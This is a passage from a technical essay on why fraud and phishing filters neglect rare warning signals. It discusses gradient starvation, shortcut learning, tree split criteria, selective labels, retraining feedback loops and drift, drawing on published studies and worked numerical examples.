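*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020; published at a conference in 2021) offered a broader definition. It studied very wide neural networks, whose outputs are approximately linear in their parameters, so what the network learns can be split into separate directions, called features. A feature's strength reflects how prominent it is and how well it lines up with the labels. The network's response to a feature is roughly how much it uses that feature after training.

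"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the network's final response to the second. The paper proves that this happens with the log-loss when two features differ in strength and overlap slightly in the training examples.

This definition compares trained networks and doesn't track learning over time. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the proof does not explicitly show gradients shrinking during training. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) provides some direct evidence that they do, from measurements in networks that combine images with other kinds of input. When all the inputs shared one training loss, the dominant input quickly reduced the error, and the gradient for the images faded early. Adding a training signal outside the shared loss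 kept the gradients for both inputs substantial.

Pezeshki and colleagues' main illustration uses points in two curved groups. When the groups overlapped horizontally, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the groups slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor several standard changes to the training method restored the curved boundary.

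### Spectral decoupling

The remedy that Pezeshki and colleagues propose, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on weights with a penalty on the network's output. For an item with total z and a label y of +1 or −1, the new loss is

log(1 + exp(−yz)) + (λ/2) × z²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the λ in the 2018 theorem. The ordinary log-loss keeps falling as z becomes more extreme, so a network can always reduce it by giving more weight to its strongest feature. With the penalty, there is a best value of z, beyond which the total loss rises. If λ is 0.1, that value corresponds to a confidence of about 84%.

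The researchers tested the method on coloured images of handwritten digits, which the network had to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. They had flipped a quarter of the labels, so a network using shape alone could be expected to reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label in 80–90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images, and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%. The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned colour, but it had also learned shape and was less confident about colour. The researchers used the test conditions to tune every method they compared, which is impossible for attacks that have not happened yet.

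A second test is closer to the problem of rare signals. The task is to tell blond hair from dark in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images. Spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the group of images where the classifier does worst, from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

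Puli and colleagues later repeated the comparison with more careful tuning and found a much smaller gain. Their ordinary network reached 72.8% on the worst group, because changing the learning rate and the weight penalty alone could raise the figure by more than 20 points. They also ran tests on Waterbirds, where the background of a photograph usually matches the type of bird, and CivilComments, where mentions of certain demographic groups are associated with toxic comments.

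| Training method, and whether the tuning used slice labels | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with slice labels | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Spectral decoupling, with slice labels | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Ordinary, without slice labels | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Spectral decoupling, without slice labels | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

The figures are worst-group accuracies, averaged over only two runs. Spectral decoupling still helps in every case, including when nobody has labelled the vulnerable slices, which is the usual situation with a blind spot. CivilComments is the dataset most similar to email here, and it shows a gain of 7 to 10 points.

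However, it would not help when B never appears without A. The loss is lowest when every item has the best value of z for its label. Suppose that value is m for harmful items and −m for harmless ones. A classifier with b = −m, w_A = 2m and w_B = 0 then gives every item its best value, whether or not the item contains B, so B's weight is again zero.

A low base rate also makes the penalty harder to use, because it pulls all totals towards zero, while a harmless item in a stream with 0.1% phishing should have a total of about −7. For CelebA, Pezeshki and colleagues used a variant with a separate target and penalty strength for each class, which gave them four settings to tune. A fraud filter would probably need a similar variant.

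### How a weaker feature can win

In their main example, Puli and colleagues used one feature that predicts the label perfectly and a shortcut that agrees with the label only 90% of the time but has values 10 times as large. The other 298 features are pure noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The classifier got every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

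The classifier relies on the shortcut because the maximum-margin rule favors the smallest weights that achieve a given margin. The shortcut's values are 10 times as large as the perfect feature's, so it needs only a tenth of the weight to produce the same margin. The shortcut gets about 100 training examples wrong, but the classifier can correct those by giving small weights to their particular pattern of noise. The total weight is still smaller than if the classifier relied on the perfect feature. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens, with high probability, when the shortcut has few exceptions, its values are large enough and there are enough noise features.

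A similar calculation suggests how a filter could fail to learn B even when B appears alone. Suppose that every phishing email also has 100 details that no other email shares, such as an unusual surname or an invoice number. Suppose too that no legitimate email contains A or B, and that the bulk of legitimate mail fixes b at −1. The features of each phishing email must then add 2 to its score. In the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, B contributes 10/110 of that 2 for the 10 emails with only B, and their unique details contribute the rest, so B's weight is only 0.18. For the 900 emails with A, A contributes 900/1,000 of the 2, so its weight is 1.8.

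This filter would classify all its training emails correctly. But a new email with only B would have none of the memorised details, so its total would be −0.82 and the filter would classify it as harmless. A new email with only A would have a total of 0.8, and the filter would classify it as harmful. The example is artificial, but real filters that read the text of an email have thousands of such details to memorise.

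Puli and colleagues propose encouraging equal margins on all training items, whereas ordinary training only sets a minimum. They call this margin control and offer four loss functions for it, one of which is spectral decoupling. They argue that equal margins can explain why decoupling works in their example, and that Pezeshki and colleagues' theory cannot, because the example violates one of its assumptions. Their proof assumes that one feature determines the label perfectly. A signal found in 1% of attacks does not, so the proof gives less reason to trust the remedy for B than for the hair colour or the bird.

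### Predictivity and availability

A feature can be strong in two different ways, which both arguments treat as one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates predictivity, how reliably a feature indicates the label, from availability, how easily a model can extract the feature from the input.

They created artificial data with two features and varied both properties. They made a feature more available by scaling it up, which can also represent repeating it in many places. They made a feature less available by passing it through layers of a random network, so that a model would have to undo the transformation. They then measured how much more a trained network relied on the available feature than the best possible classifier would.

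In one test, the more available feature was 64 times larger than the other but was right less often, 85% of the time compared with 90%. Networks relied on the larger feature more than they should have, and deeper networks did so even more. Linear models had little of this bias. Image networks showed the same bias when the researchers drew one feature as a larger shape than the other.

Their theory gives a rule for networks with one hidden layer of standard (ReLU) units. The network relies more on whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 60% of the time has a μ of 0.25. By this rule, the network would rely more on the less predictive feature if its scale were a little more than five times the other's. The proof uses several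 approximations and establishes the direction of the bias but not its size.

Availability, as well as rarity, helps explain why a filter may miss a signal such as changed bank details. The filter receives a domain's age directly as a single number, and the domain's reputation score and search ranking may also reflect it. To spot changed bank details, the filter may have to find the account numbers in an email and in earlier invoices, then compare them. If so, engineers could do the comparison in advance and give the filter the result as a separate feature.

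### Why two proofs about linear models disagree

Puli and colleagues prove that linear models can rely too heavily on a shortcut, whereas Hermann and colleagues prove that linear networks have no bias towards available features. Both can be right because the proofs concern different situations. Hermann and colleagues assume two equally common classes, unlimited data, very little variation within each class and no noise features, and their analysis does not involve margins. Puli and colleagues study a classifier trained on a limited number of examples, including exceptions to the shortcut, with plenty of noise features that it can use to memorise those exceptions.

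Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that the assumption of little variation hides the problem. They study linear networks trained on clusters of examples, using squared error. If the centres of the clusters point in unrelated directions, the final weight on a cluster's direction is, apart from its sign,

weight = π × m / (S + π × m²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero and S is the average variance within clusters. Take m = 1 and compare a cluster that holds 45% of the data with one that holds 1%. If S is 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.91, so the rare cluster hardly suffers. If S is 0.1, they are 0.82 and 0.09. The more the examples vary, the more a linear model favours the common pattern.

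Phishing emails vary a lot, so the second case is presumably more realistic. Lim and colleagues also show that as the penalty in spectral decoupling grows, the decision boundary approaches the one that squared error produces, which still favours the common pattern. Maximum margins therefore cannot be the only cause of this preference. Their work also fits the topic more closely than the other proofs do, because their shortcuts get their strength from being common rather than large.

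### Whether the optimiser matters too

An optimiser is the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the weights, and two optimisers can produce different classifiers from the same loss. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares ordinary gradient descent with Adam, a popular alternative that scales the step for each weight separately. On artificial data, a small network trained with gradient descent learned a straight boundary, while one trained with Adam learned a curved boundary closer to the best possible. The paper also reports that Adam made networks more robust to misleading features. However, switching to Adam made no difference on Pezeshki and colleagues' curved groups of points, so the benefit seems to depend on the data.

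*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) cites an analysis by LaBonte and Muthukumar of a task where the label depends on a combination of two inputs and neither is informative alone. Stochastic gradient descent, which trains on a few examples at a time, favoured a simple shortcut over the combination. Some signs of fraud also depend on a combination. A new payee account is usually innocent, and so is an email from a long-standing supplier, but the two together deserve a closer look.

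*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) makes a related argument about transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The gradient in each direction is roughly the remaining error multiplied by the curvature of the loss, and the paper finds that curvature is much greater for grammatical patterns than for meaning. Training therefore makes faster progress on grammar. An email filter would likewise learn typical phrasing well before it learned what the sender wants. However, the argument only explains why some features are learned slowly, and these may still catch up if training continues.

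Almost all the experimental evidence for these theories comes from artificial data, photographs and online comments. The same mathematics applies to fraud and phishing filters, but researchers don't yet know how much gradient starvation affects them in practice. They also don't know whether a neglected signal is absent from a network or present but unused, which matters for remedies such as retraining only the last layer.

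### Whether boosted trees behave the same way

Most of the theory above does not cover boosted trees, which many fraud filters use and Stripe's used until 2022, but part of the mechanism still applies. With log-loss, the error that each new tree has to correct on a harmful item is again 1 − p, so an item that already scores 98% has little influence on the next tree.

But a tree picks one feature at a time and splits the data on it, so a rare signal has no influence until the tree splits on it. A common way to choose a split is to compute 2np(1 − p) for each group, where n is the number of items in the group and p is the share that are fraudulent, and pick the split that reduces the total most.

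In a hypothetical set of 100,000 transactions, 200 are fraudulent. Signal A appears in 150 frauds and 850 honest transactions, and signal B appears in 6 frauds and no honest transactions.

| Split | Total before | Group with the signal | Group without it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On signal A | 399.2 | 255.0 | 99.9 | about 44 |
| On signal B | 399.2 | 0 | 387.2 | about 12 |

The tree splits on A first, although 85% of the transactions with A are honest and all of those with B are fraudulent. It can still split on B later. If the six frauds with B lack A, splitting the remaining group on B would again reduce the total by about 12. If they all have A, splitting the group with A would reduce it by about 9. Starvation is weak here because A is far from conclusive, so a fraud with A still has an error of 0.85 after the first split. The tree would pass over B only if other features kept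 offering larger reductions, which is quite possible when a filter examines hundreds of them.

A more serious obstacle is the minimum leaf size, the smallest group that a split may create. If an engineer sets it to 20 transactions, the tree cannot split off the six with B, however reliable B is. Some boosting programs instead set a minimum on the sum of p(1 − p) over the group, where p is each transaction's current score. When every transaction starts at the base rate of 0.2%, this sum is about 2.0 for the group with A and 0.012 for the group with B, so a minimum of 1 would allow the split on A but not the one on B.

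Boosting programs also tend to rank splits by a different formula, in which the main term is

(sum of errors)² / (sum of p(1 − p) + c)

where c is a penalty that makes small groups less attractive. With c at 0, splitting on A scores less than four times as high as splitting on B. With c at 1, it scores about 200 times as high. As with the penalty in logistic regression, an ordinary safeguard against overfitting does much of the damage to the rare signal.

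### An older name for the problem

Researchers studying decision rules described this difficulty long before anyone wrote about gradient starvation. A rule-based classifier can be written as a list of alternatives, or disjuncts, such as "A is present, or B is present". A small disjunct covers few training examples. Holte, Acker and Porter reported in 1989 that small disjuncts account for a disproportionate share of a classifier's errors. In a 2004 survey of learning from rare data, Weiss distinguished rare classes from rare cases within a class. Fraud is a rare class, and fraud that shows only signal B is a rare case within it.

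This older work also explains why engineers are wary of small groups. A rule based on a handful of examples may reflect a coincidence. With a base rate of 0.2%, the chance that two randomly chosen transactions are both fraudulent is about 4 in a million, so if a filter tests a million possible rules that each cover two transactions, about four should look perfect by accident. The chance that six randomly chosen transactions are all fraudulent is less than 1 in a quadrillion, so coincidence is a poor reason to exclude B, though it is a good reason to distrust groups of two.

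A better reason to be careful is that frauds are not independent. One gang may commit all six using the same device or merchant, and a rule learned from them would stop working when the gang moved on. The counts alone aren't enough to distinguish a lasting sign of fraud from one gang's habits, so someone has to check whether the six cases came from different attackers before lowering the minimum to let B in.

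## The view that deployment conditions are at fault

A filter can learn a rare signal and still never act on it, because the trained model only produces a score. What happens to an item then depends on the threshold and on how many items reviewers have time to check. On this view, the model may have only a modest weakness, such as scoring the rare signal somewhat too low. The weakness lasts because an item that nobody reviews or reports usually enters the next round of training labeled as harmless.

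If the alert budget is the cause, the attacks that a filter misses should score well above ordinary traffic, just below the cutoff for review. They should score about the same as ordinary traffic if the cause is instead the learning objective, with training having given the signal no weight.

### A full review queue

Suppose that a bank's reviewers can check 100 payments a day, or 500 in a five-day week, and that they start with the highest scores. To keep the example simple, assume that the scores are accurate, so 72% of payments with a score of 0.72 are fraudulent. One week's highest-scoring payments might look like this:

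| Payments | Number | Score | Reviewed | Frauds found | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several strong features | 300 | 0.95 | 300 | 285 | 0 |
| One strong feature | 300 | 0.80 | 200 | 160 | 80 |
| Signal B only | 25 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

The filter has learned signal B. But payments with strong features fill the review budget, so reviewers never reach a payment scored 0.72. Recall is 82% for the three groups together and zero for signal B. The bank's managers would see little wrong, because 89% of alerts turn out to be fraud.

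Better training would not help, because the scores are already right. The bank would need either 25% more review capacity, to cover all 625 payments, or a rule that reserves some reviews for payments with signal B. If reviewers swapped 25 of the payments scored 0.80 for the 25 with signal B, they would find 18 frauds a week in those reviews instead of 20, but the bank would gain 25 labels for a kind of payment that its reviewers currently never see.

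In practice, fraud detection systems may be limited to very few alerts. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) describes work with Worldline, a large payment company, on a system that raised 100 alerts a day from about 200,000 transactions.

Their figures also show why a real score of 0.72 may be much weaker evidence of fraud than in the example. Engineers often train fraud filters on equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments, which pushes the scores up. In the Worldline data, 0.13% of all cards were fraudulent. The share was 62% among cards scoring above 0.99 and 23% among those scoring above 0.95, but only 0.35% among those scoring between 0.49 and 0.51. A card that scored 0.72 was therefore probably genuine, and reviewers had good reason to start with other cards.

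### Which outcomes come back

A missed attack can still improve the filter if someone later discovers it. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes how this works, based on experience at the travel site Booking.com. Labels come from the company's own investigators and from outside reports, such as a card issuer's notice of fraud. Both can be late or incomplete, and when the filter automatically blocks a transaction, no outside report can reveal whether it was fraudulent. Researchers call the resulting data selective labels because the filter's decisions affect which true outcomes become known.

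| What happens to the item | Card payment | Email |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks it | The payment never completes, so no dispute can confirm the fraud | It stays in quarantine unless someone asks for its release |
| A reviewer checks it | The investigator records fraud or genuine | The analyst records phishing or legitimate |
| It passes, and someone complains later | The dispute marks it as fraud | The report marks it as phishing |
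| It passes, and nobody complains | It counts as genuine | It counts as legitimate |

Card fraud that a filter misses has a good chance of being reported later. The victim has a reason to dispute an unfamiliar charge, since the bank will usually return the money. The dispute often leads to a chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank reverses the payment and recovers the money from the merchant. Disputes are imperfect evidence of fraud, because some people never check their statements and others dispute purchases they did make. But a dispute doesn't depend on the filter's score, so it can expose a kind of fraud that the filter rates as safe.

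A missed phishing email often leaves no such record. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, 2023) studied how 126 people responded to real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector, without telling them the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled most participants, even IT experts, while most participants easily recognised others as phishing.

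People who don't recognise a phishing page won't report it, and Draganovic and colleagues point out that those who do recognise it will often just close it. The reports that do arrive probably over-represent clumsy attacks. If so, retraining on them would mostly teach the filter to catch phishing that people can already spot, although the study did not test this.

Companies discover some phishing when money goes missing. In the invented company, a supplier will eventually ask why nobody has paid its invoice. But the finance department may not trace the loss to a particular email, or may never tell the company that runs the filter.

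### Three rounds of retraining

A simple model shows how far the two cases can diverge. A card filter and an email filter each start with 50 past items that had signal B and no strong feature, 36 of them labelled harmful. Each filter scores such items by the share labelled harmful, which is 0.72, and reviewers again see only items that score at least 0.80.

Attackers then adopt the method, and in each round 95 of the 100 new items with signal B alone are harmful. After each round, the filters retrain on all past items, and anything that nobody has reviewed or reported is labeled harmless. In the first round, cardholders dispute 90 of the 95 frauds in time for retraining. Email users report 10 of the 95 phishing emails in every round.

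| | Card items labelled harmful | Card filter's score | Emails labelled harmful | Email filter's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 36 of 50 | 0.72 | 36 of 50 | 0.72 |
| After round 1 | 126 of 150 | 0.84 | 46 of 150 | 0.31 |
| After round 2 | 221 of 250 | 0.88 | 56 of 250 | 0.22 |
| After round 3 | 316 of 350 | 0.90 | 66 of 350 | 0.19 |

One round of disputes raises the card filter's score for these payments enough that reviewers see them, and the reviewers then correctly label all 95 frauds in each later round. The email filter's score falls to 0.19, even though the signal has become more reliable, because each round adds another 85 phishing emails mislabelled as legitimate.

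If h is the share of these items that are harmful and r is the share of missed attacks that someone reports, the score of items that nobody reviews approaches h × r. For the emails, this is 0.95 × 10/95, or 0.10. Users would have to report more than 80 of every 95 missed emails for the score to exceed 0.80. The reporting rates here are assumptions, but a rate that high seems unlikely for phishing.

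The decline can be avoided. It happens because the email filter treats the lack of a complaint as evidence that an email was safe. If the provider left unreported emails out of training, the score would rise to 0.77 after the first round. But the provider would need to get examples of legitimate email from another source, which could bring back the artifacts that come from combining two sources.

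The decline also makes the cause harder to identify, because after enough rounds a signal the filter once recognised can look like one it never learned. Anyone investigating a blind spot would need to know how earlier versions scored the same items.

### How late the labels arrive

The card filter in the example got its labels before it retrained, which is not always realistic. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) measured how long after its first fraud each compromised card was blocked in a real fraud-detection system. Only 1% of the cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day, though most were blocked within a week to ten days. Cardholders reported some frauds weeks later.

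A filter retrained every night on the previous day's payments would therefore treat much of the new fraud as genuine payments. Waiting longer gives cleaner labels but leaves the filter out of date. *Minimizing the Societal Cost of Credit Card Fraud* (Showalter and Wu, 2019) notes that fraud-detection studies often ignore the delay in labeling. The measured delays also understate the problem, because they leave out cards on which nobody ever noticed the fraud.

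To deal with this, Carcillo and colleagues averaged the scores of two classifiers. The first learns from old transactions whose outcomes are probably settled, and the second learns from recent alerts that investigators have checked. The second helps the system adapt quickly, but it cannot learn from fraud that never raised an alert. Suppose the first classifier has learned from disputes to score a payment with signal B at 0.90, while the second scores it at 0.20. If the two count equally, the final score is 0.55 and reviewers still don't see the payment.

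Delay can also help, because later transactions on a compromised card provide more evidence. Nguyen and colleagues found that more than 90% of compromised cards had at least one further transaction within a day of the first fraud, and about 70% had at least three. They trained a neural network to classify each payment using both earlier and later ones. On a dataset of more than 30 million transactions, this network detected more frauds and more compromised cards than one that used only earlier payments. A fraud with only a weak warning sign may therefore become easier to detect within hours, before anyone disputes it.

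### Which payments reviewers should check

Reviewers who check only the highest-scoring items learn little about the rest. One remedy is exploration, which uses part of the alert budget to review items with lower scores. Tax and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between catching fraud now and learning how to catch more of it later.

Carcillo and colleagues tested the idea on 12 million transactions from 60 days. In the baseline, investigators checked the 100 highest-scoring transactions each day. In the exploratory versions, they used five of the 100 checks for other transactions, such as random ones or those with scores near 0.5. None of these versions beat the baseline unless the researchers combined it with another method, and random exploration did significantly worse.

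Labelling some transactions without checking them worked better. Each day, the researchers took 1,000 random unreviewed transactions and labelled them genuine, because almost all of them would be. This raised precision among the top 100 alerts by 5.84%.

These results are a good argument against using exploration to improve overall precision, but they provide very little evidence about rare signals. At the dataset's fraud rate of about 0.2%, five random checks a day would find one fraud every 100 days on average. They would find a type that made up 1% of all fraud about once in 27 years. The experiment therefore could not have shown whether exploration helps detect such a type, and any improvement would hardly have changed precision among the top alerts.

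The cheaper method may even make a blind spot worse. A random sample of 1,000 unreviewed transactions would contain nearly two frauds, so over the 60 days the system would learn from roughly 100 missed frauds labelled as genuine. For common types of fraud, correctly labelled examples would easily outweigh these errors. For a rare type that never reaches a reviewer, the mislabelled cases might be the only recent examples in the training data.

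Which items reviewers check also affects which changes they notice. Carcillo and colleagues cite work by Žliobaitė and colleagues, who found that checking only uncertain items can miss changes among items the classifier is confident about, and that random checks were better at finding those changes. The best strategy therefore depends on whether new attacks appear near the threshold or far below it.

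### When blocked items count as fraud

Feedback can also distort what a filter learns about its strong features. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) report in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* that companies commonly treat blocked applications as confirmed fraud when they train the next model. Some of those applications were legitimate, but nobody finds out because the accounts were never opened.

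They simulated the consequences with more than 500,000 real bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent. They began with three months of data for training, one for choosing the model and its threshold, and one for testing, then moved forward a month at a time for four rounds. They trained each new model as if every application flagged by earlier models were fraudulent. They set the threshold so that the model appeared to flag 5% of legitimate applicants.

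Among older applicants, the true share of legitimate applications that the model wrongly flagged rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last. The bank would not have known, because the rate calculated from its own labels was still 5%.

The simulation shows that label errors can build up unnoticed, but it doesn't show a blind spot growing, because Pombal and colleagues assumed that every missed fraud is eventually discovered and enters the training data correctly labelled, as in the card filter above with perfect reporting. A more direct test would leave some missed frauds labelled genuine and measure whether recall on those types of fraud fell from round to round.

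This kind of noise can, however, affect a rare signal. In the invented email company, 900 phishing emails and 600 legitimate ones contain signal A, so A is right 60% of the time. Suppose the filter flags 870 of these phishing emails and all 600 legitimate ones, and the company labels every flagged email as phishing. In the next training set, 1,470 of the 1,500 emails with A have that label, so A now appears to be right 98% of the time.

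Gradient starvation is most plausible when strong features give near-certain scores, as they now do because of the feedback. The filter may then stop learning from any phishing email that contains both signals, even though A was never reliable enough to justify such scores. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, but it suggests that deployment and the learning objective can reinforce each other.

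### Changes that raise no alarm

Drift is a change in harmful or legitimate behaviour after training. Attackers may adapt to a filter, and honest customers may change how they shop. Either change can make a strong feature less useful, and errors can then result from the filter's neglect of other signals while that feature worked.

Pombal and colleagues tested a version of this by adding two artificial features to their bank data. The features made fraud easier to detect for one group of applicants during training but were useless afterwards, as if fraudsters had adapted. The best-performing of the 50 models they trained relied mostly on the new features and failed to learn some useful patterns in the original data.

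Deployment triggered this failure, but the problem began in training, when the models did not learn the other patterns. If they had, the change would have done less damage. The result therefore supports blaming the learning objective at least as much as it supports blaming deployment conditions.

Companies may notice such changes late. According to *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019), engineers mostly diagnose drift in card fraud when a filter's error rate rises. That works only if they learn of the errors. In the retraining example, the email filter misses 95 phishing emails in each round, but its operator's records show only 10 misses.

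Another option is to monitor incoming items for changes, which requires no labels but cannot show whether the risk has changed. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves that a company cannot guarantee the current fraud rate among automatically approved payments without assuming something about how outcomes change over time.

The proof compares two possible worlds with identical records so far. In one, all the approved payments whose outcomes are still unknown are genuine, and in the other they are all fraudulent. Any procedure that relies on the records must make the same decision in both, so it can't guarantee a low fraud rate in both.

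Deng's solution is to audit random payments and assume a limit on how quickly risk can rise. The current fraud rate is then at most the average rate when the audited payments occurred, plus the assumed daily rise multiplied by the average age of the audits. Suppose the company tolerates a fraud rate of 1% among approved payments and its audits support an upper limit of 0.6%. If the risk can rise by 0.02 percentage points a day, audits with an average age of 10 days give a limit of 0.8%, and approval can continue. An average age of 30 days gives 1.2%, so payments have to go back to human review.

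Audits need the same reviewers who handle alerts, and can take up much of their time. Deng tested the method on three financial-crime datasets with simulated audits. Even without allowing for drift, people had to review between 24% and 46% of all events, whereas Worldline's investigators could label only about 0.2% of transactions. The comparison is rough because the datasets and risk limits differ, but a gap of more than a hundredfold suggests that few card companies could review enough transactions to get this guarantee. The guarantee would also cover only the overall fraud rate, which could stay within the limit even if the filter missed every instance of a rare type of fraud.

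### Evidence from deployed filters

The most useful first-hand case is in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), which uses data from a security company whose detector finds phishing websites with deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to sort through by hand.

The researchers found that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the remaining pages, they found evasion techniques that security experts had known for decades. These findings suggest that kinds of phishing that were new or missing from the training data caused more problems than sophisticated attacks on the model. They are also better evidence for drift or incomplete data than for gradient starvation, which can only affect signals that were in the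 training data.

Draganovic and colleagues describe what appears to be the same system. It compares each page with the websites of known brands and scores how closely they match. It marks high-scoring pages as phishing, queues middling ones for manual inspection, and passes low-scoring ones as benign. The queue also supplies difficult examples for improving the detector.

The 9,000 pages came from the middle group and are known because their scores were high enough for someone to check them. A phishing page with a low score would not have entered the queue or the study. The case shows how a review queue can correct a filter's errors near its threshold, but not how many attacks passed with low scores. Draganovic and colleagues note that companies tune such detectors to keep false alarms down, which lets a significant number of phishing sites through.

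Other parts of a system can catch what one filter misses. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences, which combine machine learning with other methods in several layers. An attacker has to get past all of them. Tax and colleagues describe fraud investigators who search for new trends and write rules to catch similar cases. A rule could send every payment with signal B to a reviewer without any retraining, but only after someone discovers the first case.

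None of these accounts reports recall by attack type. Stripe has published only overall ranges, the Worldline study focuses on alert precision, and the phishing study counts uncertain pages. Operators also seem to have published few accounts in 2025 or 2026 of the attack types their filters missed. The pages from July 2022 may not be typical of phishing now.

Showalter and Wu describe banks and retailers as extremely secretive about fraud, which may explain part of the gap. But some operators may not know the figures themselves. An email provider cannot calculate its recall on a kind of phishing without knowing how many such emails got through, and it seldom finds that out.

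## The view that relying on strong features is usually right

Neglecting a signal may be reasonable, though the explanations so far treat it as a fault to correct. A company with a limited alert budget should use it where reviewers will find the most fraud, and a few common features usually show where that is. FRAUDGUESS, which describes a system that looks for new types of fraud, reports that three to five of more than 400 features generally suffice.

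The reliability of a signal is also hard to estimate from few examples. In the invented email company, the 20% chance that an email with only signal B is phishing is estimated from just 50 emails, and its 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 33%. A rule that flags these emails might therefore raise anywhere from two to eight false alarms for every phishing email it catches. Signal A appears in 1,500 emails, so its interval is much narrower, at 60% plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. A penalty on large weights limits the damage from uncertain estimates like the one for B, and gradient starvation may have a similar effect without being designed to (implicit regularisation).

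Still, this is a better reason for giving B a small weight than for giving it none. An email with B has only an 11% chance of being phishing, but that is more than 100 times the chance for the average email. The case for ignoring B therefore depends mostly on how little the company would gain from using it and how much harm the extra false alarms would do.

### Diminishing returns

In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, the statistician David Hand (2006) argued that simple models capture most of the achievable improvement, and that the remaining gains are often smaller than the uncertainties of real use. He was comparing simple classifiers with complex ones, not common signals with rare ones, but much of his reasoning applies to any late refinement of a model.

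His first example has d predictors, each with correlation τ to the outcome and ρ to one another. His formula simplifies to

share of variation explained = dτ² / (1 + (d − 1)ρ)

If τ is 0.5, one predictor explains 25% of the variation. When ρ is 0, each further predictor adds another 25%. When ρ is 0.9, a second predictor raises the total only to 26.3%, and adding more can never raise it above 27.8%, because each new predictor mostly duplicates the first. The high-ρ case fits a signal B that usually accompanies A. It fits less well when B appears in attacks that lack A, because B then adds information that A does not provide.

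Hand also compared linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that uses a weighted sum of the features, with the best published results he could find on ten randomly sampled public datasets. The linear method achieved between 85% and 100% of the best method's improvement over putting every item in the largest class, and more than 90% on seven of the ten datasets. The exact weights often matter little. When the features are highly correlated, equal weights produce nearly the same scores as the best possible weights. Hand calls this the flat maximum effect.

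Changes after training can then erase the complex model's advantage. Hand had records of 92,258 personal loans that a British bank made between 1993 and 1997. He trained a linear model and a decision tree on 2,500 early customers and tested both on later ones. The tree did better at first, but its lead had faded by about the 40,000th customer. Because the loans ran for two years, the bank would have reached roughly that customer by the time it knew the outcomes it needed for training, so the tree would have lost its advantage by the time the bank could use it.

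### The replies to Hand

In *Comment*, one of four comments the journal published on the paper, Friedman (2006) objected to measuring the share of possible improvement, because costs depend on the number of errors. He pointed out that if a program that reads zip codes makes twice as many mistakes, the post office pays twice as much to handle the misdirected mail. On more than half of Hand's datasets, the linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best method, and on one it made nearly six times as many. Friedman added that engineers can also restrict how closely modern methods fit the training data, so the risk of drift is not a reason to prefer older ones.

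In his *Rejoinder* (2006), Hand accepted that both readings of the figures were right. But he doubted that even a tenfold reduction in the error rate, from 0.001 to 0.0001, would mean much, because a slight change in the data could cancel it. He thought such changes were more likely in fields like credit scoring and fraud detection than in science and engineering.

Fraud is an awkward example for Hand, however. At a base rate of 0.1%, a filter that flags nothing has an error rate of only 0.1%, so this standard could make an excellent fraud filter look barely useful. Hand criticised error rate as a measure but used it because most published comparisons do. For fraud, Friedman's approach of counting the cost of errors is more useful.

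Diminishing returns are common but not inevitable. Stine (2006), in *Comment*, constructed four predictors that are equally correlated with the outcome. The first explains 3% of the variation, two explain 11%, three explain 24% and all four explain 100%. Stine did not claim that this was typical, but warned that people who look only for simple models will find only simple models. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised in "Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress"*, largely supported Hand with results from decision trees on 15 datasets, but on four of them the second level added more accuracy than the first.

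Gayler (2006), a credit-scoring practitioner, wrote in *Comment* that lenders value stability because they may use a model for years, and its oldest data are often three years old when it is first used. Gayler suggested fitting a simple linear model first, then fitting a tree to its errors. If the tree's patterns stop holding, most of the prediction still comes from the linear model. A fraud filter could use the same arrangement to give a rare signal some influence without changing how it uses its strong features.

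Hand does not quite defend ignoring B, either. He quotes the statistician Hoadley's warning against letting any one variable dominate, because its relationship to the outcome may change. In his rejoinder, Hand suggests that adding well-chosen variables usually improves a classifier more than changing the method does.

### Fewer false alarms, but larger frauds

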